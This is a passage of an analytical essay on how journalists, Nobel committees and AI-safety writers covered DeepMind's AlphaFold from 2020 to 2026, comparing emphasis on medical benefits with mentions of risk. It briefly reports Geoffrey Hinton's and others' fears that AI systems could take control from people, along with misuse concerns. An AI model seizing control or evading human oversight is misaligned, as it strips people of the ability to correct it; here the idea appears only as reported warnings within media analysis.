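| Kahn (Fortune, feature) | Drugs for cancer and Alzheimer's disease | Four DeepMind staff, two from CASP, three other scientists | An earlier dispute over patient records, access undecided |
| MIT Technology Review | Drug design, understanding disease | Two DeepMind staff, one CASP organiser, two rival researchers, one other biologist | Slower than some rival methods |
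| Scientific American (from *Nature*) | Life sciences, drug discovery | Two DeepMind staff, two from CASP, four other scientists | Weaker on protein complexes, researchers may leave the field |

All nine named medicine as a leading benefit, and none mentioned any danger from AI, whether from misuse, accidents or the speed of progress.

Nine articles cannot show how often the press as a whole mentioned danger. They are all in English and were not chosen at random, and three are reprints that may be shorter than the originals. Even if 28 per cent of all articles had mentioned danger, a random sample of nine would include none of those articles about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The sample does support the narrower conclusion that someone who followed the story in a few large outlets would probably have read about medicine and nothing about risk.

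### Whom the reporters asked

Nearly everyone quoted in the nine articles worked at DeepMind, helped run or judge CASP, or studied proteins. The main exception was Vincent Marconi, an Emory University researcher who had helped lead a trial of a covid-19 drug. No reporter quoted a specialist in biosecurity or AI risk.

John Moult, the contest's co-founder, appears in seven of the articles, and Janet Thornton of the European Bioinformatics Institute appears in five. Four of the articles repeat Venki Ramakrishnan's phrase "stunning advance", which DeepMind had included in its announcement. MIT Technology Review quoted Thornton from a press conference the week before the results became public, so at least some journalists had time to prepare and had met the same experts. Kahn's feature was an exclusive, with interviews and photographs from inside DeepMind.

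The company's influence over sources only partly explains why the coverage was so uniform. The BBC quoted nobody from DeepMind, yet its report had the same emphasis as the others. The outside scientists were themselves enthusiastic. Moult and Thornton had each wondered whether they would live to see the problem solved, and AlphaFold 2 had just helped Lupas with a membrane protein his laboratory had struggled with. Protein scientists were the right people to ask whether the result was real and what it was good for, but they had less reason to raise misuse unprompted. A reporter who wanted to ask about misuse would have had trouble finding someone to call, since the few discussions of AI and biosecurity in 2020 often involved only "a handful of individuals", according to Griffin and colleagues.

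Some journalists did look for a downside. Tech Brew (2020), a technology newsletter, included a paragraph labelled "The flip side" in its report of 2 December. The paragraph explained that AlphaFold's decision-making was opaque and reported that some critics thought it "laughable" to call the problem solved.

Williams was the most critical of the nine. He wrote that companies such as DeepMind and its parent, Alphabet, might become central to medical science, and that an alliance between large technology and drug companies would attract scrutiny. He also raised privacy concerns about DeepMind's work with Google Health and guessed that Google might charge drug companies for access through its cloud business. So a reporter could write about the medical benefits and still be suspicious of the company. Williams's suspicions were about money, data and corporate power, already familiar subjects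 in reporting on Google.

Most of these articles left room for doubt, which does not fit well with a simple version of the benefit-framing explanation, in which a hopeful story leaves readers and reporters none. The one doubt missing from them is about danger. Its absence could equally well mean that the danger was small or that nobody the reporters consulted had thought about it.

The articles were less even-handed about AlphaFold's indirect effects. Several credited it with benefits that depend on designing new proteins. Kahn reported Thornton's hopes for more nutritious crops and plastic-digesting enzymes, and quoted Ian Holmes, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley, on what might follow if scientists could engineer proteins "to any purpose". AlphaFold 2 could contribute to these goals only as one tool among several. A reporter who counts indirect benefits should also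 ask about indirect harms, because "any purpose" includes bad ones. It would also be fair to leave out both and judge AlphaFold 2 by what it does on its own.

### Surprise without alarm

Reporters also printed evidence for the other possible warning, that AI might solve hard problems sooner than experts expected. Metz wrote in The New York Times that many scientists had assumed the solution was years or even decades away. Mohammed AlQuraishi told MIT Technology Review that he had expected the step from the 2018 results to those of 2020 to take ten years, and that the speed was "shocking, in a way". Williams recalled that DeepMind's victory at Go had also come a decade early.

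Several reporters also described DeepMind's ultimate goal. Kahn wrote that Hassabis had co-founded the company to create artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can learn many different tasks and do them at least as well as people. Callaway, in *Nature*, described the long-term goal as "broad, human-like intelligence". Williams called the company's mission to "solve intelligence" simple but extreme, and added that computer scientists disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence was any closer.

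A reader could conclude from these facts that a company trying to build human-level AI had just beaten expert forecasts by years, for the second time. None of the reporters treated this as a reason for concern, although people had been warning publicly about such systems for several years. Like DeepMind, Kahn generalised optimistically from AlphaFold. He ended his feature by predicting that AI would solve more scientific mysteries, and named fusion, dark matter and superconductors as candidates.

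Some of the people involved described being scared. Jumper told Williams that the system's performance in late 2019 was "quite scarily good", and Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, a DeepMind researcher, told Kahn that she had felt "quite scared" when she saw the accuracy of one batch of predictions. Both feared a mistake. Tunyasuvunakool thought she had accidentally tested the system on proteins from its training data, and her team spent days looking for the error. A few months later an outside biologist told the team that its model of a coronavirus protein conflicted with a 2006 paper. After a frantic month the team learned that the old experiment was sound but researchers had misinterpreted it, and that AlphaFold had been right about almost everything. These episodes added suspense to a story about discovery. They also showed an AI system surprising the people who built it, but neither reporter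 explored that.

There was some reason to stay calm about the pace of progress. The Economist judged that AlphaFold 2 was not as far ahead of its field as DeepMind's Go program had been, since many groups were already applying machine learning to proteins with encouraging results. The contest scores partly support this. On targets of middling difficulty, the best predictions from other teams scored about 75, up ten points in two years, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. At five points a year, the other teams would have needed roughly three more years to catch up. This projection is crude because progress might have slowed near the top of the scale, and the other teams had borrowed some of DeepMind's ideas from 2018. The gap was also wider on the hardest proteins. Still, the scores suggest that by 2020 DeepMind was years, not decades, ahead of its rivals, whatever biologists had expected earlier.

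Callaway came closest to describing a downside of rapid progress. AlQuraishi told him that many researchers would probably leave structure prediction because its core problem had arguably been solved. An AI system was making skilled people's expertise less valuable, but Callaway presented this as a sign of how large the breakthrough was. AlQuraishi, who worked in the field himself, called the result one of the most significant of his lifetime.

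The same articles offer a little evidence on whether reporters worried less about AlphaFold because its domain was narrow. If so, they should have sounded more anxious when they mentioned other kinds of AI. Metz and The Economist both mentioned face recognition, which was controversial by 2020, but only as a familiar example of the same technology. Kahn compared the commercial value of AlphaFold 2 with that of GPT-3, OpenAI's text-writing system and a forerunner of the models behind today's chatbots. He wrote that GPT-3's value was "unproven", while AlphaFold 2 could help a drug company at once. Nothing in these comments suggests that the reporters saw AlphaFold as a safe exception to a dangerous technology, but they are passing remarks in articles about proteins and don't show how the same outlets covered AI elsewhere.

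### A protein story in a pandemic

AlphaFold's results came out when the news from biology had suddenly turned good. Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November 2020 that their covid-19 vaccine worked, and two more developers reported success within the next two weeks. British regulators authorised the first of these vaccines on 2 December. By then, readers had spent most of a year learning about spike proteins and antibodies.

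Eight of the nine articles mentioned the coronavirus or the pandemic. The pandemic gave reporters a way to make an abstract result matter to people who had never thought about protein structure. The Economist introduced proteins with a list ranging from muscle and hair to the spike protein, which lets coronaviruses invade human cells, "thereby shutting down entire economies". The BBC used the spike protein to show why shapes matter in medicine.

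Metz wrote that AlphaFold came too late to make a significant difference to covid-19 but might speed up the response to future pandemics. Lupas said that if scientists could quickly learn the shapes of a new virus's proteins, they could screen every licensed drug against them and perhaps "face the next pandemic with the drugs we already have". David Baker's laboratory had taken several months to design proteins that neutralise the coronavirus, and he hoped to cut that to a couple of weeks. Marconi cautioned that clinical trials would still take time.

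Reporters used the pandemic only to explain AlphaFold's benefits, though it could just as easily have made people think about biological danger. We can't compare the announcement with one made in an ordinary year to see whether the timing caused that emphasis, but later coverage offers some evidence. When DeepMind opened its database in July 2021, Axios' *AI accelerates solving some of biology's longtime cellular mysteries* (2021) explained its importance in terms of medicines and of antibiotics that could disable resistant bacteria. Fortune (2021) reported that experiments had settled the structures of only 17 per cent of human proteins, and that scientists thought the database's impact on biology might be second only to that of the human genome. Neither explanation depended on covid-19. The pandemic probably made the medical story easier to tell in 2020, but reporters kept telling it when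 they had other examples.

### Marking the coverage of 2022

When the AlphaFold Database expanded in July 2022, the science writer Niko McCarty, writing for Asimov Press, graded six outlets' coverage out of ten. He gave *New Scientist* nine, *MIT Technology Review* eight, NBC News seven, *Science* six, The Verge four and *Nature* three, an average of a little over six.

McCarty rewarded accuracy and original reporting. He praised New Scientist, despite a headline he thought misleading, for quoting two London scientists on what AlphaFold could not do. He marked down The Verge because every quotation in its story came from a press release or DeepMind's blog. He argued that coverage was weak because large owners who wanted clicks had bought many outlets, and badly paid science journalists had to produce several articles a day and often had no choice but to copy quotations from press releases.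 He offered little evidence of this in the AlphaFold stories beyond The Verge's quotations. If he is right, reporters pass on a company's choice of emphasis mainly because they lack the time to find a different one.

McCarty's own piece contains two errors. He dated the joint press release that introduced the human protein database to 22 July 2022, but EMBL-EBI issued it on 22 July 2021. He also misstated how accurate the predictions were when he criticised *Nature* for implying that AlphaFold had determined 200 million structures. He wrote that 65 per cent of the predictions were not highly accurate and "only 45 percent" were accurate enough for many applications.

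*Nature*'s report has different figures. Callaway (2022), in *‘The entire protein universe’*, wrote that about 35 per cent of the 214 million predictions were highly accurate, meaning as good as experimental structures, and that another 45 per cent were good enough to rely on for many applications. The two groups do not overlap, so they have to be added:

35% + 45% = 80%

About 171 million predictions were therefore useful for many purposes, and about 43 million were not. On McCarty's reading, about 118 million were not useful. Prospect's *DeepMind has predicted the shape of every protein known to science* (2022) supports the lower figure, because it also describes the 45 per cent as an additional group. Some predictions in the remaining fifth are not mistakes, because certain proteins have no settled shape to predict.

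McCarty was right about other things. *Nature* had to correct its introductory line, which originally said that AlphaFold had covered nearly every known species. The database covers nearly every organism for which scientists have protein sequences, a much smaller group. The corrected line still said that AlphaFold had "determined" the structures, which many readers would take to mean that it had measured them. *Nature* deserved to lose marks for that, though perhaps fewer than McCarty took away.

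He did not fault anyone for failing to ask about misuse, and he considered AlphaFold the most useful demonstration of AI's capabilities so far. Yet Callaway's report contains details that a biosecurity specialist might have wanted to discuss. Jan Kosinski, a structural modeller in Hamburg, said that his team had spent three weeks predicting all the proteins of a disease-causing organism and that now "we can just download all the models". Eduard Porta Pardo, a biologist in Barcelona, welcomed the database as "another barrier of entry that you remove". Both were describing a convenience for honest researchers. Callaway did not raise the question of uplift, which is whether the database would also help people who intended harm.

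DeepMind's announcement of the expanded database included its sentence about consulting experts, which gave reporters a lead they had lacked in 2020. Neither Callaway nor Prospect followed it up. One sentence is easy to miss in a long announcement, and two articles are a small sample, but this counts against the idea that a brief mention in 2020 would have been enough to change the coverage.

### Testing the medical promise

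If the press got something wrong, it was most likely AlphaFold's effect on medicine. Kahn wrote in 2020 that AlphaFold 2 would probably bring drugs to market sooner, "potentially shaving years and hundreds of millions of dollars" from their development. In the same feature, Kahn wrote that measuring one protein structure by X-ray crystallography cost about $120,000 and took about a year. A drug company that gets the structure from a computer for free saves roughly that much on each protein it studies. It may gain more if nobody has managed to crystallise the protein. Savings of hundreds of millions would have to come mainly from choosing better drug candidates or having fewer of them fail.

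Two medicinal chemists explained to Prospect in August 2022 why they did not expect AlphaFold to greatly speed up drug discovery. Derek Lowe, who has worked for several large drug companies, said it was "not going to suddenly turbocharge drug discovery, unfortunately". He said that 85 to 90 per cent of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, mostly because the researchers chose the wrong protein to target or because the drug did unforeseen harm. Knowing a protein's shape does not solve either problem, he said.

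Ash Jogalekar, who worked for a drug-discovery software company, said that chemists looking for a drug need to know how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, and that the protein's structure alone is not enough to predict this accurately. Moving a single amino acid can drastically change the strength of the binding. The structure can shorten the list of molecules worth testing, but a molecule that binds well must still survive in the body, reach the right place and then be cleared from it. Prospect gives estimates that 37 to 50 per cent of human proteins contain disordered, or floppy, regions, and some of the most important ones have no pocket for a drug to fit into.

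Both men compared AlphaFold to the Human Genome Project, which gave biologists an enormous resource but led to few of the gene-based medicines its promoters had promised over the following twenty years. They expected AlphaFold to be very valuable for basic research but much less so for patients, at least at first.

The effects measured so far fit that forecast. The Innovation Growth Lab found an increase in novel structures among AlphaFold 2's users, which is a gain for basic research if the tool caused it. But a structure is an early step towards a medicine, and counting structures doesn't show whether more drugs succeed in trials. The headlines were wrong about medicine, but the better articles were right from the start. Metz, for example, reported on the first day that AlphaFold would affect only a small part of the process of developing a medicine.

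These criticisms may also partly weaken the case for a warning about misuse. If a protein's structure is only a helpful hint to a chemist looking for a drug, it may be only a hint to someone who wants to cause harm. But most of the failures Lowe described happen because a drug has to help patients without hurting them, and a person who wants to cause harm does not face that test. The sceptics had shown that the press overstated AlphaFold's power to cure, but not that AlphaFold was harmless, and no one in the Prospect article discussed whether it was.

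### Later complaints

Later disputes over AlphaFold were also mostly about openness and the tool's future rather than danger. In 2024 scientists protested that they could not get the code of AlphaFold 3. In 2026 Scientific American quoted AlQuraishi, who called a newer drug-discovery system a major advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" but objected that "we know nothing of the details". When Google DeepMind's decision to break up the AlphaFold team became public that July, reporters asked what would become of a useful tool, and one headline said that scientists weren't alarmed.

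## The Nobel week of October 2024: two AI prizes and two kinds of story

The 2024 Nobel Prizes put AlphaFold in the news next to the kind of AI that many people already feared. On Tuesday 8 October, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks that began in the 1980s. On Wednesday, it awarded half of the chemistry prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold 2, and the other half to David Baker for designing new proteins. Baker's prize-winning work did not use machine learning, as Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* pointed out, so AlphaFold was the only AI work recognised by the chemistry prize.

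The same institution and many of the same news organisations described two AI prizes about a day apart. If they mentioned danger on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, a difference between the prizes probably explains why.

### How the Academy justified the prizes

Hopfield's network stores patterns, such as images, and recovers them from damaged copies. Each stored image is a state in which the network's energy, a quantity borrowed from physics, is low. Given a damaged image, the network adjusts its nodes step by step to lower this energy until it reaches the most similar stored image. Hinton built on this to make the Boltzmann machine, which learns the typical features of a set of examples and can produce new examples of the same kind.

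The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) called this work the foundation of today's machine learning. Ellen Moons, who chaired the physics committee, said the work had "already been of the greatest benefit" and gave the development of new materials as an example. The Academy's chemistry release, *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024), was just as hopeful, highlighting research on antibiotic resistance and on enzymes that decompose plastic. Neither release mentioned risk.

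Moons was more guarded in person. Presenting the physics prize to journalists, she said the rapid development of machine learning had "also raised concerns about our future" and that people shared a responsibility to use it safely and ethically, according to DW's *Nobel Prize* (2024). Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity* reported that, on social media, the Nobel Committee called the technology a new item in humanity's toolbox "which we can choose to use for good purposes".

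The two committees differed again at the award ceremony on 10 December. Moons repeated her call for safe and ethical use. Johan Åqvist, speaking for the chemistry committee, did not mention danger in his *Award ceremony speech* (2024). He said that AlphaFold had caused a revolution in structural biochemistry, and listed virus inhibitors and nanomaterials among Baker's designs.

Another speaker did connect biology with danger that evening. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* reports that Astrid Söderbergh Widding, who chairs the board of the Nobel Foundation, opened the ceremony by recalling the atomic bomb. She spoke of whole fields of research, saying that only international collaboration could manage the "unimaginable consequences" that genetic technologies and AI might bring.

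### What Hinton and Hopfield said

Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On the day of the announcement he told reporters that he would do the same work again, but that he worried systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control. AFP (2024) reported that Hopfield called recent advances "very unnerving", because nobody who builds a system from many interacting parts can be sure that nothing unwanted is hidden in it. He also compared machine learning to work on viruses and nuclear energy, which can help or harm society, according to ABC News' *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics*.

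Adam Smith, who telephones new laureates for the Nobel Prize website, asked Hinton what could be done about his fears about AI. In Smith's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton replied that nobody had a simple recipe, but that governments could force large companies to spend much more on safety research. Smith brought up the Asilomar conferences, where biologists had discussed the dangers of their new techniques. Hinton thought they were a good model, though he expected AI to be harder to control because it has many more practical uses.

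Hinton went into more detail in December in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), where he distinguished the harm people could do by misusing AI from the danger of AI itself taking over. His examples of misuse included fake videos, cyber-attacks and the design of viruses like the one that causes covid-19. He thought it "crazy" to publish the weights of large models, because anyone could then retrain them for harmful purposes. He guessed that AI had an even chance of becoming smarter than people within four to 19 years, and he regretted not having worried about this sooner.

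Hinton devoted his Nobel lecture to Boltzmann machines and warned about AI in his banquet speech two days later. He began the speech by saying that the committees in physics and chemistry had both recognised "dramatic progress" in neural networks. He then listed mass surveillance, phishing, "terrible new viruses" and weapons that choose their own targets, and ended with the danger of losing control to digital beings more intelligent than ourselves.

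In the speech, Hinton treated the chemistry prize as a sign that neural networks were advancing quickly, though he did not name AlphaFold, and he said that the risks came from this rapid progress. No other laureate that year came as close to using AlphaFold as a warning about AI progress.

### What Hassabis and Baker said

Smith also telephoned Hassabis, and in the interview, *Demis Hassabis* (2024), they discussed what such powerful tools leave for the individual scientist to do. Hassabis said that AI systems were very good at finding patterns in data but could not work out the right question or hypothesis, which had to come from a person. Smith did not ask him about danger. At a press conference the same day, Hassabis said that AI "just sort of analyses data right now", according to Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment*.

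This description makes Hinton's fear of losing control seem remote, since a program that only responds to a scientist's questions has no plans of its own. It is less reassuring about misuse, because the person asking may have bad intentions. Hassabis was also careful to limit the description to the present. The slides for his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), end by describing artificial general intelligence as "the ultimate general-purpose tool" for understanding the universe.

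Hassabis gave warnings too. At a press conference in London he said society had to think very hard about how to allow the good uses of AI while "mitigating against the bad use cases and the risks", as TAG24's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry goes to trio of scientists* (2024) reported. The next day Amna Nawaz of the American broadcaster PBS described Hinton's fears to him and asked whether he shared them. He called his own view "more moderate", according to the transcript by Nawaz and Merchant, *Winner of Nobel Prize in chemistry describes how his work could transform lives*. He spoke first about curing diseases, new energy sources and the climate. Then he named several open problems: how to control AI systems, how to interpret what they do and which values they should have. He believed people would solve these with enough time and effort.

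Two of Hassabis's lecture slides dealt with safety. According to one, DeepMind had consulted more than 30 biosecurity and bioethics experts about AlphaFold "to ensure the benefits outweighed any risks". The company's 2022 account had described a broader mix of specialists, so the slide may overstate the size of the biosecurity review. According to the other slide, a technology as transformative as artificial general intelligence required "exceptional care and foresight". Hassabis thus presented AlphaFold's risks as already considered by experts, and warned only about systems that did not yet exist.

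Baker spoke most directly about the misuse of protein research. In *Transcript from an interview with David Baker* (2024), he says that people sometimes ask whether AI methods for designing proteins could do harm. He called this "certainly possible in principle" and said that his field took it seriously. He also said that nature had already produced the 1918 flu and Ebola, and that he saw much more potential for good than for harm. The existence of these viruses does not show how much danger a design tool would add. Baker was also talking about design tools, not AlphaFold.

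### Two days of news

The clearest comparison comes from the Associated Press (AP), whose reports many outlets reprint. AP opened its physics story, which ABC News carried, by saying that machine learning was changing how people live and work but also created "new threats for humanity". It then quoted warnings from Hinton and Moons. The next day, AP's *Nobel Prize in chemistry honors 3 scientists who used AI* (2024) began with the potential for new drugs and materials. It mentioned danger only near the end, where the reporters noted that Hinton, another laureate that week, had also worked at Google and quoted his fear that people might not be able to control AI.

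Other outlets made similar choices. Fortune's headline was *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man of alarm* (Confino, 2024), and Popular Science's headline said he had won for work he feared. Reuters opened its report on the chemistry prize with advances in areas such as drug development (Ahlander, Pollard and Mannes, 2024). Semafor's *Chemistry Nobel Prize goes to AI pioneers* (2024) credited AlphaFold with improving drug design and basic science.

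TAG24 is an exception. It reported that "both the physics and chemistry laureates" had warned of the risks of AI, and gave the subject its own section of the chemistry story, but Hassabis was the only chemistry laureate it quoted on risk. It also wrote that he had echoed Hinton's fear of AI taking control, although the remark it printed was about bad uses of AI. Its readers would have thought the laureates agreed more than they did.

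Some coverage of Hinton's prize also left out the dangers of AI. Scientific American focused its article on both awards on a dispute over whether neural networks belong to physics. Some physicists felt that computer science had taken attention meant for their field, and others replied that the work drew on physical ideas such as energy. The article has no warnings about AI, though Hinton had issued several two days earlier. Axios, which also covered both prizes together, wrote that AI was raising concerns about putting "cutting-edge science in the hands of bad actors". That sentence came closer to a warning about misuse than most of the coverage did, but it referred to AI in science generally.

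Some reporters also confused predicting protein structures with designing them. Nawaz introduced AlphaFold as a system that can "predict and even design" protein structures and credited it to all three chemistry laureates. This mistake could have made AlphaFold seem more dangerous, but she asked what the work might mean for medicines and vaccines.

### Speaker, subject or system

The Academy's press releases for the two prizes were both hopeful, so they don't explain why the coverage differed. The physics release emphasized benefits, and reporters wrote about danger anyway. This is evidence against the simplest version of the benefit-framing explanation, in which an official emphasis on benefits is enough to keep risk out of the news.

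Hinton's role explains more, because reporters already knew him as the scientist who had left Google to warn people about AI, and he repeated the warning as soon as he won. AP and PBS then used his words to mention danger in their coverage of the chemistry prize. But some of the concern was about neural networks themselves. Hopfield had his own reasons for unease. Moons raised the subject on behalf of the committee, though she surely knew Hinton's views and her caution may owe something to him. Michael Krämer, a physicist in Aachen, told DW that a political discussion of AI's potential dangers was "absolutely necessary".

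Hassabis's two interviews offer a better-controlled comparison than the two prizes do, because they involved the same man and the same prize and were only a day apart. Smith did not ask about danger, and Hassabis talked about tools and research. When Nawaz asked about it, Hassabis listed several unsolved problems. The question made a difference, although Nawaz would have had less reason to ask it without Hinton.

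A famous source who warns of danger makes a story about risk more likely, but reporters still choose whether to report the warning. AP interviewed Hassabis in London on the day he spoke there about bad uses of AI, but the warning it reported came from Hinton. The 2020 reports on AlphaFold 2 had quoted no famous source who warned of danger.

None of these people warned that AlphaFold itself was dangerous. Even the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of AI, used it as a good example. The institute had organised a 2023 open letter, which Hopfield signed, calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners*, Aguirre (2024) praised Hinton and Hopfield for "sounding the alarm" and said that AlphaFold showed the benefits of developing narrow AI safely to solve specific problems, instead of racing to release powerful models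 that nobody understands.

This directly supports the idea that AlphaFold's narrow domain protected its reputation, because the institute had every reason to mention any danger it saw. It also fits the simpler explanation that AlphaFold posed little danger.

The comparison between the prizes has other weaknesses. The physics prize honoured methods behind a whole technology, including chatbots, while the chemistry prize honoured one use of it, so the coverage may have differed because the risks differed. Hinton had left his employer, but Hassabis still ran his company. The physics prize was also announced first, so reporters could draw on that story when they covered the chemistry prize on Wednesday.

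ChatGPT had also made AI familiar by then, and Hinton told journalists that he regularly asked GPT-4 questions. Readers in 2024 needed less explanation of why someone might fear AI than readers in 2020, whichever prize they were reading about. The physics winners were worried about AI, and no comparably famous scientist warned about AlphaFold that week, so the effect of the speaker can't be separated from the effect of the subject.

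### The authority of a prize

The science writer Philip Ball worried in *Who won the Nobel Prizes of 2024?* (The New World, 2024) that the physics prize would seem to validate Hinton's "errant comments" on what AI can already do and whether it threatens humanity's survival. He wrote that Nobel Prizes were notorious for giving people "undeserved guru status". Ball also had doubts about AlphaFold, but they concerned hype about drug discovery.

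In University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows*, Hinton said his new fame would make people take him more seriously when he talked about the risks of AI. He also told BetaKit that the Nobel committee had recognised his advocacy for AI safety. The Academy's citation does not support this, since it mentions only "foundational discoveries and inventions".

Ball was right that a prize for inventing a method does not make someone a reliable forecaster of its consequences. But Hinton had backed neural networks for decades while most of his field dismissed them, which is a reason to listen to him on what they can learn. His record is weaker evidence about whether people will be able to control them, as he admitted. In his December interview, he called it equally crazy to be certain that everything would be fine or that AI would take over.

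Hassabis's prize recognised AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. It does not guarantee faster cures, just as Hinton's prize does not guarantee that his fears will come true. At a press conference in Stockholm, Hassabis said he hoped that within five to ten years AI might cut the average time needed to discover a drug from ten years to months or even weeks (AP Archive, *Demis Hassabis explains what can be expected next with his groundbreaking discoveries*, 2024). He acknowledged that a protein's structure was only one part of that work.

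Hassabis, too, later warned about AI as a Nobel laureate. In an interview at an international summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He was talking about competition over powerful new AI, and he added that rules to control it work only if most nations agree to them. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) mentioned his prize in reporting the interview.

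## How AI-safety writers read the result, and whether it foretold wider progress

None of the reporters in the 2020 sample quoted a specialist in the dangers of AI. Some of these specialists did write about AlphaFold 2 that week on their own sites, where they could raise the subject of risk without prompting from a press office. They had the motive and the space to describe any obvious danger they saw.

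### Reactions in the first week

LessWrong is a web forum where people have discussed the dangers of advanced AI since 2009. On the day of the announcement, adamShimi (2020), in *[Linkpost] AlphaFold*, shared DeepMind's post there and called the result "just net positive, even judged by a safety mindset", because it put AI to good use without really improving what AI could do.

Other members disagreed, at least in part. DirectedEvolution wrote that advances in bioengineering might make biological weapons easier to create, and that advances in AI create more demand for AI. James_Miller thought the result might draw money and talent into the field and so speed up the arrival of a general superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything. dxu saw little direct danger but took the result, like the victories of DeepMind's Go program, as a reason to expect powerful AI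 sooner.

adamShimi conceded that drawing more people into AI was probably a real problem. The original post had been about existential risk from AI, meaning the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. GPT-3 added to that danger directly, adamShimi thought, and AlphaFold did not.

The thread contained both of the warnings that the newspapers left out, but neither got much attention. Only five of the 22 comments dealt with danger, and most of the others were about biology, even though the forum was full of people who worried about AI. Readers gave 41 points to a comment asking how AlphaFold 2 would cope with proteins that have no known relatives, and four points to dxu's comment on timelines. Points are a rough guide, since members can add them years later and may be rewarding expertise.

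Some AI-safety writers also underestimated AlphaFold. The commenter johnswentworth predicted that it would make little difference to biology or medicine, because researchers mainly need to know which reactions a protein takes part in and how fast they go, and the shape reveals little about either. That may yet prove right for medicine, but more than three million people have since used the AlphaFold database. Vanessa Kosoy suggested using a protein's folded shape in rough simulations to narrow down what it might bind to, and another member replied that this would be harder in practice. Kosoy then reasoned from the physics that a system able to predict folding should eventually be able to predict binding. In 2024 AlphaFold 3 did a good part of what Kosoy had expected.

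Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, discussed AlphaFold in issue 226 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that it pointed to a future in which people explore or even answer many fundamental questions by "dumping compute into a system" that can learn. Like DeepMind, he generalised from proteins to science as a whole, and he mentioned no danger. His emphasis on computing power fits AlphaFold less well than it fits some later systems, because DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on fairly modest hardware and its designers' ideas mattered a great deal.

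Clark also covered AI's risks in the same issue, including a new database of AI accidents, a police ban on commercial face recognition and Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, who had co-written a paper on the risks of very large language models. Clark had read a draft and wanted to see more papers like it. He was also surprised that the makers of a Chinese language model had published no study of its biases. He thus associated language models with possible harm and AlphaFold with discovery. This is consistent with AlphaFold's narrow domain keeping people calm, but also with AlphaFold simply being the safer system.

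Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, used AlphaFold against people who had doubted him. In 2008 he said he expected superintelligences to solve protein folding, and some people asked how he could know it was solvable. He later wrote that AlphaFold 2 had solved it while falling far short of superintelligence. He was implying that the sceptics might also be wrong about other things they thought no machine could do.

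A reader replied that AlphaFold 2 had not fully solved the problem, because it relies on the sequences of related proteins and a protein invented from scratch has no relatives. Yudkowsky agreed that something was missing, and described a harder version of the problem, which is to find a protein that performs a given chemical function in wet, crowded surroundings. He said nobody had solved that, which was why nobody yet had general-purpose molecular machines made of protein. AlphaFold 2 therefore proved wrong the people who thought structure prediction was out of reach, but it left open the design problem on which his larger fears depended.

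### The argument from expert surprise

The argument behind dxu's brief remark about timelines starts from the forecasts of the scientists who knew protein structure best. They expected the problem to last for many more years, some of them for decades, but a learning system solved most of it in 2020. The specialists had therefore misjudged what such systems could soon do. If they did so for a general reason, such as a habit of judging future methods by present ones, then experts in other fields are probably making the same mistake, and their timetables are also too long.

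AlphaFold 2's modest hardware strengthens the argument. Many organisations could have afforded the computers DeepMind used, so the main obstacle was a shortage of ideas, and it is very hard to forecast when someone will have the right one. If the system had needed the world's largest computer, a similar success elsewhere would have had to wait for another machine of that size.

The doubtful step is the one from proteins to other fields. How far a surprise should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was to happen anyway. Suppose that a reader in 2020 saw a 30 per cent chance that experts' timetables for AI were generally too long. Suppose also that a success as startling as AlphaFold's had a 60 per cent chance of occurring by then if the timetables were too long, and a 20 per cent chance if they were about right. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for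 revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what follows from them:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

The reader's confidence in the warning should rise from 30 per cent to 56. But if companies look for problems where they expect a quick success, and announce only the attempts that work, startling successes would be fairly common even if most timetables were sound. Raising the chance of such a success to 80 per cent if the warning is right, and 50 per cent if most timetables are sound, lowers the result to 41 per cent, which is still above the original 30.

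DeepMind chose its problem with a clear success in mind, as John Moult observed when the team broke up. Researchers predicting protein structure also had about 170,000 measured structures for a system to learn from, a score to improve and a regular blind test. Few other scientific problems are so well suited to machine learning.

The blind test made the result believable without making the problem easier, so people had better grounds for drawing conclusions from AlphaFold than from most announcements about AI. The data and the score did make the problem easier, but the experts knew about both, and Mohammed AlQuraishi's forecast after the 2018 contest was still years too slow. Favourable conditions therefore help explain why AlphaFold 2 succeeded, but not why people who knew those conditions well were so surprised.

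The objection limits how far the warning applies. In 2020 it would have been rash to conclude that AI was about to master problems with few solved examples, or problems whose answers can't be checked quickly. If the objection is correct, later surprises should have come mainly in fields that resemble protein prediction, but they should have been more widespread if experts underestimate AI more generally.

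### The mathematical results of 2026

Some of the largest surprises since then have come in mathematics. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns points on a flat plane and asks how many pairs of them can lie exactly one unit apart. If you place *n* points in a row, you get *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found an arrangement that does slightly better, with about

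*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. Since log log *n* keeps growing, though extremely slowly, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014. That is a small number, but it does not shrink as *n* grows, so the conjecture is false.

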